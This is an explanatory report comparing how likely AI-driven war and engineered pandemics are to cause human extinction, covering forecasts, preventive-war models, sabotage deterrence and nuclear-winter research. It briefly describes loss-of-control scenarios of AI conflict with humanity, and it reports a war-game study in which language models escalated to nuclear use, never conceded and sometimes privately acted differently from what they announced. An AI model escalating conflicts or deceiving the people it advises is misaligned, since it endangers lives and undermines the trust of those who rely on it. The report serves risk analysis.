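# Is AI-driven war or an engineered pandemic more likely to cause human extinction?

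## What is being compared, and what counts as extinction?

Human extinction means that no human beings are left alive. Two ways people might bring it about are a war caused by very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and a pandemic of a pathogen that people have made or altered. This report compares how likely each is to kill everyone. War is the more familiar danger, and the strongest states already hold thousands of nuclear weapons. A pathogen, however, can spread without anyone having to aim it at the last survivors.

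Research on extinction usually separates natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts, from hazards that people create. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) concludes that natural hazards are extremely unlikely to end the species and that the risk from human-made ones is far more uncertain. Wars and engineered pandemics are both human-made, and estimates of their risk differ partly because people use the same terms to mean different things.

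### The two pathways

In the narrow sense, "AI-driven war" means that AI causes or escalates a war between states. The main worry is great power conflict, or war between the states with large nuclear arsenals. In the broad sense, the term also covers a violent conflict between an AI system and humanity. Such a conflict requires a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. Researchers most often discuss a version involving something close to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

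The answer can depend on which of these senses is meant. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and describes loss of control as the AI scenario with the most direct link to extinction. Someone could therefore consistently hold that an engineered pandemic is more likely to cause extinction than a war between states, but less likely to do so than a war between AI and humanity.

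The broad sense includes AI systems that are not hostile to people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that badly specified objectives, or unexpected behaviour in new conditions, can make a system dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that reshapes the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to human survival. Calling this a war stretches the usual meaning of the word, although any serious attempt to stop such a system would soon resemble a war.

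An engineered pandemic is a worldwide epidemic of a pathogen that people have made or altered. The wider term "human-caused epidemic" also covers unaltered pathogens that escape from a laboratory or are used as weapons. Release may be deliberate or accidental, which affects how often one should expect it. An accident requires only a mistake in a laboratory, without any intent to harm, while a deliberate release on a world scale requires someone with both the means and the wish to do enormous harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects groups with that wish to be rare, but also expects advances in biology to give more of them the means.

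After an outbreak, it may be hard to tell whether people had any part in causing it. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated extinction risks, including experts and "superforecasters", who have a measured record of accurate short-range predictions. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers decided to count outbreaks in fractions. If a panel of experts gives a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, it counts as 0.3 of a laboratory escape.

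An AI system might also start the war or release the pathogen itself, and some of those cases belong to both pathways.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction biologically, as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. By this definition, a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives, and a group that can no longer have children is not extinct until its last member dies. Surveys sometimes use a looser definition, and the XPT counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, hoped to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members. Had it succeeded, humanity would not have been extinct in the biological sense, but might have been by the XPT's definition.

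A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity without ending the species. Thresholds vary. One proposal that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, whereas the XPT required at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die within it. In a world of more than eight billion people, that is over 800 million deaths. *The extinction tournament*, an essay on the XPT, questions whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over several decades. Extinction requires roughly ten times as many deaths as the XPT's threshold, including those of the people who are hardest to reach.

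Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Besides extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki name an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no influence over where civilisation goes. Disempowerment could happen without any violent deaths, so an existential catastrophe need not be a global catastrophe. The boundaries of the term are still debated, and Greaves works through several ways of drawing them in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

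An estimate for one of these categories is easily mistaken for an estimate of another. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. That figure includes futures in which civilisation collapses permanently but some people survive, so it is not the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites it in a sentence about the likelihood of "full human extinction", having warned early in the review that the terms "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" might be used interchangeably. Williams lists it as 3.3% under existential catastrophe and cautions that it is hard to compare with the extinction estimates beside it.

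That mistake probably distorts estimates for AI more, because permanent disempowerment is a central worry about AI and hardly arises with a virus. A comparison that treats estimates of existential risk as estimates of extinction risk will therefore tend to overstate the relative risk from AI. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends writing "extinction" when one means extinction.

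### Splitting the probability into steps

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a catastrophe starts causing damage, how it reaches a global scale, and how it reaches everyone. Each question has its own line of defence: prevention, then response, then the resilience of whoever remains. Written as probabilities, the questions give a formula that works for wars and pandemics alike:

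**P(extinction) = P(event begins) × P(it becomes global, given that it begins) × P(no survivors, given that it is global)**

"Global" means that the event becomes at least a global catastrophe. If several events could occur in the period, as with laboratory accidents, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them becomes a global catastrophe.

The product follows from the multiplication rule of probability, which does not assume that the steps are independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of a similar split of their own. This matters because the steps share causes. A war that has killed a tenth of humanity has probably also wrecked harvests, ports and governments on which the survivors would depend. Each step's probability must therefore be conditional on the steps before it. For example, the chance that an ordinary epidemic kills everyone is close to nil, but that is the wrong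 number to use for an epidemic that has already killed 800 million people.

Suppose the figures for the rest of the century were as follows. They are invented, and only the arithmetic matters.

| Invented figures | War | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Event begins | 20% | 4% |
| Becomes global, given that it begins | 25% | 5% |
| No survivors, given that it is global | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Extinction** | **0.005% (1 in 20,000)** | **0.01% (1 in 10,000)** |

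In this made-up case, war is five times as likely as an engineered pandemic to begin and twenty-five times as likely to become a global catastrophe (5% against 0.2%), but only half as likely to cause extinction. A government that cared about the next 800 million deaths would be right to worry about war first.

The ranking is also easily reversed. If the chance that a global war leaves no survivors were 3 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, war would be the more likely cause of extinction, and no evidence now available could show which figure is right. Proportional changes matter more than absolute ones because these risks are multiplied together. As *Defense in depth* observes, halving any one of them halves the total, however small it was.

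### From a yearly chance to a chance by 2100

Some estimates cover a single year and others cover the period up to a given date, so they need a common time period to be comparable. If an event has probability *p* each year, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − *p* for one year and (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* years. The chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The median expert estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is 0.3% a year. Over the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, that adds up to a risk of about 20% (1 − 0.997^74). Multiplying 0.3% by 74 gives 22%, which is close, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. At 2% a year, it gives an impossible 148%, while the correct figure is 78%.

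The experts' 20% estimate is the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, or roughly one person in 80,000, which is far short of extinction.

It also assumes a constant rate, which there is reason to doubt. The study asked only about the year 2028. Its median rose to 1.5% if AI systems matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the Institute, working with the organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The total risk over a period is 1 minus the product of the chances of getting through each year. A rate of 1.5% for all 74 years would give 67%. Ten years at 1.5% and then 64 years at 0.3%, if safeguards caught up, would give 29%.

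The risk for a whole period can also be converted to a yearly risk. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* does this for XPT forecasts covering the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, using the formula 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/78), where *P* is the risk for the whole period. This helps when two sources use different horizons. At a constant yearly risk, Ord's 1 in 30 over a hundred years is equivalent to about 2.5% over 74 years.

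### Why there is no frequency to count

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction directly by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because it has never happened. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) begins from this problem. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone who examines the record must belong to a species that has survived, whatever the odds were.

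They found a partial way around the survivorship problem. With a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*), so a long survival makes high rates hard to believe. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been above about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. A looser test, which rules out rates that give less than a one-in-ten chance of survival, puts the limit at 1 in 87,000. They then modelled the survivorship problem in several ways and found that it seriously weakens these limits only under assumptions they consider implausible.

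But the limits apply only to risks that our ancestors also faced, and they explicitly exclude nuclear and biological warfare. Because the record since 1945 is only 81 years long, running the looser test on it rules out only yearly extinction rates above about 2.8%. The test can't be run for superintelligence because there is no record.

Forecasters in the XPT had the same difficulty with nuclear catastrophe, a much less severe outcome than extinction. The base rate they cited most often was zero, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", which takes 3 divided by the number of event-free years as a rough upper limit on the yearly chance. One team said the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. An event that has never happened can still have a nonzero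 probability, but 10 of 161 forecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly 0.

Splitting the question into steps helps because evidence exists for some of them. Past wars, crises that nearly turned nuclear, laboratory accidents and old weapons programmes offer evidence on whether a war or a release begins. People must still decide which events to count, and Williams reports that XPT forecasters disagreed over whether to include attempted attacks, suspected escapes and near misses. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement and reference classes (sets of comparable past events) to turn AI test results into yearly probabilities. All its forecasts are highly uncertain.

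Evidence on whether an event becomes global is thinner. The 1918 influenza, the deadliest pandemic of the past century or so, killed between 1% and 5% of humanity by the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, well short of the 10% threshold. Whether a nuclear war would become global depends largely on nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities might cause. Researchers can study that only with models, which give conflicting results.

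No case bears directly on whether a global catastrophe would leave survivors, but one can estimate the chance by dividing one forecast by another. XPT superforecasters gave medians of 4% for nuclear catastrophe and 0.074% for nuclear extinction by 2100, which suggests a roughly 1 in 54 chance that such a catastrophe leaves fewer than 5,000 people. This estimate is still opinion, from a field where, according to Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, feedback on accuracy is slow and there are few good proxies for long-run outcomes.

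The remaining evidence concerns where people live and what they could live on. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) reviews research on which places could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics and several other disasters, and finds that isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government help most often. Australia does well across the widest range of disasters, but even it would need continued trade. No place does well against all of them. Such findings can make survival somewhere more or less plausible, but they can't settle whether the chance of no survivors is 5% or 0.1%, the difference that decided the ranking in the invented example above.

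## How could superintelligent systems bring states to war, and how likely is that?

In the narrow sense of AI-driven war, the first factor in the extinction formula is the chance that AI causes a great power war. In most of the mechanisms researchers describe, superintelligent systems would lead to war through the decisions of human leaders, who might have too little time to think, misjudge a rival's strength, or come to believe they must fight now or lose later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss these mechanisms as dangers of a race between the United States and China. They also list ways AI might make war less likely, and they consider the overall effect very hard to predict.

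### Less time to decide

Automated forces can find targets and fire faster than people can confer. When one side has them, its rivals have a reason to automate too, and everyone has less time to check a warning before acting on it.

Past false alarms show why staff need time to check warnings of an attack. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each one to rule it out. If they had mistaken one alarm in 100,000 for a real attack, the chance of a disastrous mistake would have been about 0.14% a year, given 144 alarms a year. If haste had made such errors ten times as common, the chance would have been about 1.4% a year.

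A government could go further and let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such states probably have the most reason to fear that an attack would kill their leaders before they could respond. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. Even a state that kept to it could use AI for everything short of the launch order. If a president had five minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on, human control would be largely formal.

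AI could also improve decisions in a crisis. It might spot a false alarm sooner than a tired officer, and it might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems learn partly from human data, including its biases, that adversaries can manipulate them, and that they may miss things people grasp intuitively. Much therefore depends on whether governments use AI to help staff dismiss false alarms, which gives leaders more time, or let it fire weapons on its own, which takes that time away.

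### Disagreement about who is stronger

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to find it if they disagree about who would win. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and a war would do each of them damage worth 0.1. State A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it will accept no less than 0.6. State B thinks its own chance is 60%, so it will accept no less than 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. If they agreed that A's chance was 60%, A would accept 0.5 and B would accept 0.3, so any division giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 and B the rest would satisfy both.

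AI makes this kind of disagreement more likely because its capabilities are hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capability as imprecise and frequently wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its military networks.

Experts disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A faster and more open race might then be safer, because states would soon share the same expectations. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors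 are already cutting corners on safety.

Better inspection would help at any speed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, whereas a human inspector could not easily forget any secrets in it. They call the idea speculative. Better inspectors would still face an obstacle that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economy as well as its armed forces.

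Disagreement about strength seems an unlikely cause of a deliberate nuclear war. If each state in the example expected a war to cost it 0.5 instead of 0.1, A would settle for 0.2 and B for 0.1, so they could still reach an agreement despite their overconfidence. Such disagreement matters more for smaller clashes that might later escalate.

### Fear that AI will find the hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after a surprise attack, so the nuclear powers hide some of their weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI might reveal the submarines, locate the mobile launchers or make missile defence effective enough to stop the weapons that survive a first strike. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that a superintelligent system could disable an enemy's command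 and control.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of this would work reliably. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, without any realistic test beforehand. In a simplified case, an attacker that can destroy each of 20 hidden launchers with 95% reliability, independently of the others, has only a 36% chance of destroying them all (0.95^20), and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. The defender can also add decoys, choose movements at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. States can take similar measures against missile defences. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was concerned about American defences.

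Fearon therefore considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He also concedes that AI could weaken a state's deterrent until the state adapted, and that efforts to restore the deterrent might create new dangers.

Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears could make leaders quick to attack. They also object that Fearon sets superintelligence aside partly because nobody can say what it would be, since a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They seem right about this, but Fearon's argument about testing does not depend on how intelligent the system is. An attacker would still be risking its cities on a calculation it could never check. The risk of war would grow if a government trusted a system because it had been right about everything else.

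### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

Preventive war is the mechanism most specific to superintelligence. Fearon explained its logic in his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*. A state about to become much stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise. This commitment problem can make war attractive even when both sides know exactly how strong they are.

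A two-period version has a declining state and a rising one dividing something worth 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and a war later with the lower probability *p*′. War costs the declining state *c* and the rising state *c*_R. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the declining state gives to the future. It attacks if

***p* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ(*p*′ + *c*_R)**

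The left side is what the declining state can expect from war now, and the right side is the best peace it could hope for. In the present, which has weight 1 − δ, the rising state might concede everything. In the future, the rising state could expect 1 − *p*′ − *c*_R from a war, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state can keep at most *p*′ + *c*_R. If the declining state expects more from fighting now than from this best possible peace, no believable promise will prevent the war.

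| Case, with δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6 | War now | Best peace | Does war pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline (*p*′ = 0.1), both costs 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Mild decline (*p*′ = 0.5), both costs 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | No |
| Steep decline, but war costs the attacker 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.28 | No |
| Steep decline, and war costs each side 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.64 | No |
| Total loss later (*p*′ = 0 and *c*_R = 0), attacker's cost 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Evenly balanced |

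The first two rows show that sudden AI leads are dangerous because a large, rapid fall in a state's strength can trigger war. If the same decline from 0.6 to 0.1 came in ten steps of 0.05, war would be worth 0.50 at the first step and peace up to 0.69, and war would not be the better choice at any later step either. The states could keep adjusting their bargain as the balance changed. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, might leave no time for that.

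Nuclear weapons help prevent war in two ways. They make attacking now more damaging to the attacker, and as long as the declining state keeps its own weapons, they also make that state more dangerous to exploit later. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion even though its population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's. If the attacker expects to lose more from retaliation than it could possibly win, the left side of the formula is negative and no future decline can make war worthwhile.

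The last row is the exception to worry about. A state that expects to lose everything, including its ability to retaliate, may be close to indifferent between peace and a war that destroys half of what is at stake. Some analysts think superintelligence could create that expectation. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that, if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power.

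Leaders might not act on such a calculation. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and that an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. There is some precedent for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack.

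But Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war because it feared a shift in power. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. AI might also ease the commitment problem if it gave states a way to make binding promises, though nobody has yet shown how that would work.

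### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to make this fear a source of stability. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They believe the superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage. The responses they describe escalate from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and recommend clear warnings, inspections and placing data centres far from cities.

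In terms of the formula, sabotage gives the declining state a way to act with smaller expected losses than war. This could prevent a war if the victim accepts the damage. But the option also makes the declining state more likely to attack first, which could lead to war if the victim retaliates.

Critics question whether the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack, which weakens any threat to punish it. MAIM also requires rivals to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is easy to recognise, a training run that has gone too far may look much like any other.

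Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt that states would hold back because superintelligence endangers everyone, including whoever builds it. In his model, "preemption" means deploying AGI before a rival does, and involves no military attack. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose deployment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, which means a loss of 1,000 for everyone. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the rival will deploy if you do not. Deploying first is worth 70 − 300, or −230. Waiting is worth −300, because the rival's deployment brings the same danger and no prize. If the loss were 10,000, deploying would still be better by 70, because the expected loss is the same whoever deploys.

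Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. The result assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can settle on mutual restraint if the danger exceeds the advantage of winning. Nuclear deterrence differs because a state that holds its fire can usually avoid the catastrophe, so the expected harm still counts against attacking.

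One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the benefits with the loser. A state that could count on a decent share would have less to fear from falling behind, so it would feel less pressure to deploy first or to attack. But it is again difficult to make such a promise believable.

### Small wars that draw in great powers

A great power war might also grow out of a smaller one. Kempkey and colleagues model this in two ways. Their first model follows a single conflict from its outbreak to direct war between great powers:

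**risk = rate of small wars × chance that great powers back opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)**

The superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War, and none led to direct war between the two, which is some evidence that the risk of escalation is low. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was always high but was managed successfully. They cite the false alarms described above and a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defend an ally. In 41.4% of those cases, the commitment failed to prevent the adversary from escalating.

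Their reading is possible, as some invented numbers show. If ten proxy wars had come close to escalating and diplomacy had a 95% chance of calming each, the chance of avoiding escalation in all ten would have been 60% (0.95^10). If diplomacy had an 80% chance each time, it would have been only 11%. So there could have been considerable danger even though no war escalated, and a modest decline in crisis management could greatly increase the risk. But the record would look the same if none of the wars had come close to escalating. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that states often use proxies precisely to avoid fighting each other directly.

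AI could weaken some of the safeguards against war. During the Cold War, the superpowers had communication channels built up over decades of crises, and often had hours to decide how to respond. Autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and fabricated video might discredit real messages. The authors see particular danger in the South China Sea, where an attack on Philippine vessels could bring in the United States by treaty. They also name India and Pakistan, which are now backed by opposing great powers, and Sudan, where at least six outside states are supporting combatants.

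In the second model, small wars are a source of background tension. The yearly risk of great power war is the usual rate of great power crises, multiplied by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by a factor for the instability that small wars add, where 1 means no effect. If there were one crisis a decade and 2% of crises led to war, the yearly risk would be 0.2%, and a factor of 1.5 would raise it to 0.3%. Part of that instability could come from weapons testing. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great power war more likely, since cheap drones in Ukraine have arguably favoured the defender.

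They judge that small wars will probably raise the risk of great power war as AI advances, but they rate only the direction of the change, so the increase may be small. They don't estimate the total risk of great power war, which is reasonable because nobody has measured most of the factors in either model.

### Language models in crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how current language models behave in simulated crises by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out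 nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases, and a model deliberately chose all-out war in only one of them. Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The other two cases were GPT-5.2's and resulted from accidents, though it had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made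 up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A player that is losing near the deadline resembles the declining state in the preventive-war calculation, because waiting will leave it with nothing.

These results are weak evidence about real wars. Only language models played, nothing real was at stake, and every game ended with a winner. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios, since each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. Companies have also released more capable models since. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes a sceptical view of the whole field and counts Payne's study among scores of similar projects.

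Payne reports that an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. The findings probably apply most to AI as an adviser. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because both sides made concessions, so an adviser that never suggests one would be a poor choice in a similar crisis.

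### How likely is such a war?

None of this research gives a probability that AI will cause a great power war. The closest forecasts are for nuclear war from any cause. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. If the yearly risk stays constant, those figures imply roughly 17% and 3.5% for 2027 to 2100. The 3.5% is close to the 4% that XPT superforecasters gave for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, although the XPT question set a far higher death toll.

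History does little to narrow the range. The United States and Russia have not fought each other directly in the 81 years since 1945, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7% on the annual chance of war between them. Over 74 years, that rate would make war almost certain. The number of past great power wars also depends on the definition, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea.

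If AI accounted for a fifth to a half of the nuclear risk in the 2024 survey, it would have about a 0.7% to 8% chance of causing a nuclear war on that scale by 2100. That share is a guess, and the range excludes great power wars that stay conventional or end early. The upper part of the range is more plausible if one state gains a sudden lead that its rivals can foresee, and the lower part if AI advances gradually, or if Fearon is right that countermeasures will preserve the ability to strike back, and leaders believe it.

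## Could a war between states kill everyone?

A nuclear war that killed ten million people would leave about 99.9% of humanity alive. To cause extinction, a war between states would also have to kill people in countries that nobody attacked, and any survivors would then have to die out. Researchers have modelled in detail the cooling and famine that a nuclear war could cause, but they have far less evidence about what would happen to the last survivors.

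### Blast, fallout and famine

In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University modelled the effects of six nuclear wars. In the largest, 4,400 warheads strike the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries. The explosions kill 360 million people, about 4% of today's world population and less than half of what the XPT required for a global catastrophe. Radioactive fallout would add to the death toll, mostly near the explosions, where the most dangerous particles land within a day. Finer particles would spread around the world, but the team did not model their effects. The latest official review, the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not evaluate fallout either.

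Hunger would cause most of the deaths. Burning cities produce soot, and soot that rises above the rain clouds can block sunlight for years. The team ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, measured in teragrams (Tg, or millions of tonnes). They then used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight in models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people each country could feed.

| Soot | Warheads and yield | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 |
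|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows cover wars between India and Pakistan. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, that each distributes its own supply to keep as many people as possible alive, and that people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock.

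With 150 Tg of soot, croplands cool by up to 14.8°C, and crop calories fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C cooler in the last Ice Age. Fishing cannot replace the lost crops, because the wild marine catch provides only about 0.5% of humanity's calories.

In the smaller wars, the collapse of trade causes much of the famine. Even with 47 Tg of soot, the world could just about feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across borders. Without trade, and if people ate only half of the animal feed, 2.5 billion would starve.

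The model uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. If all 5.3 billion people without food died, in addition to those killed directly, about a billion people would still be alive at the end of the second year of the worst war, 200,000 times the XPT's extinction threshold of 5,000.

### The dispute over soot

The size of the famine depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. The National Academies break the amount that fires produce into four factors:

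**soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of that fuel consumed × soot per kilogram consumed**

Some studies of nuclear war assume that each kilogram of fuel produces 20 grams of soot. The National Academies compare this with about 8 grams in research on burning buildings and 0.5 grams in forest fires. If nothing else changed, assuming 8 grams instead of 20 would reduce the soot from 47 Tg to about 19 Tg, and the number of people without food from 2.5 billion to roughly a billion. However, burning oil can produce 39 to 53 grams, so fires at fuel depots would raise the total.

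The effect of soot on the climate depends as much on how high it rises as on how much there is. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. They assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which exaggerates the amount, but still got only 3.7 Tg. Nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather soon removes it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 Tg directly in the upper troposphere, the climate effects were similar to those in earlier work. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about the fires, as *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also concludes.

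Alan Robock of the Rutgers-led team and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that forming clouds release, and stopped too soon, after 40 minutes. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists ran more cases with different amounts of fuel and defended the short run, but agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. They also accepted that their fire had not become a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive smoke upwards in a single column, but argued that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

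Evidence from real fires and other models supports parts of both positions. The National Academies report that heat from condensing water can raise a smoke plume by several kilometres. Smoke can also keep rising after a fire is out. In early 2020, smoke from Australian wildfires absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and climbed from 14 km to 30 km. But only about 2.5% of that smoke was black carbon, the component that absorbs sunlight most strongly. Some war simulations assume pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

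None of this settles what would happen in a war between the United States and Russia. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* points out that the Los Alamos group studied only weapons as powerful as early atomic bombs, and more powerful weapons would set fire to larger areas. On the other hand, the largest war the National Academies recommend modelling involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in the famine study.

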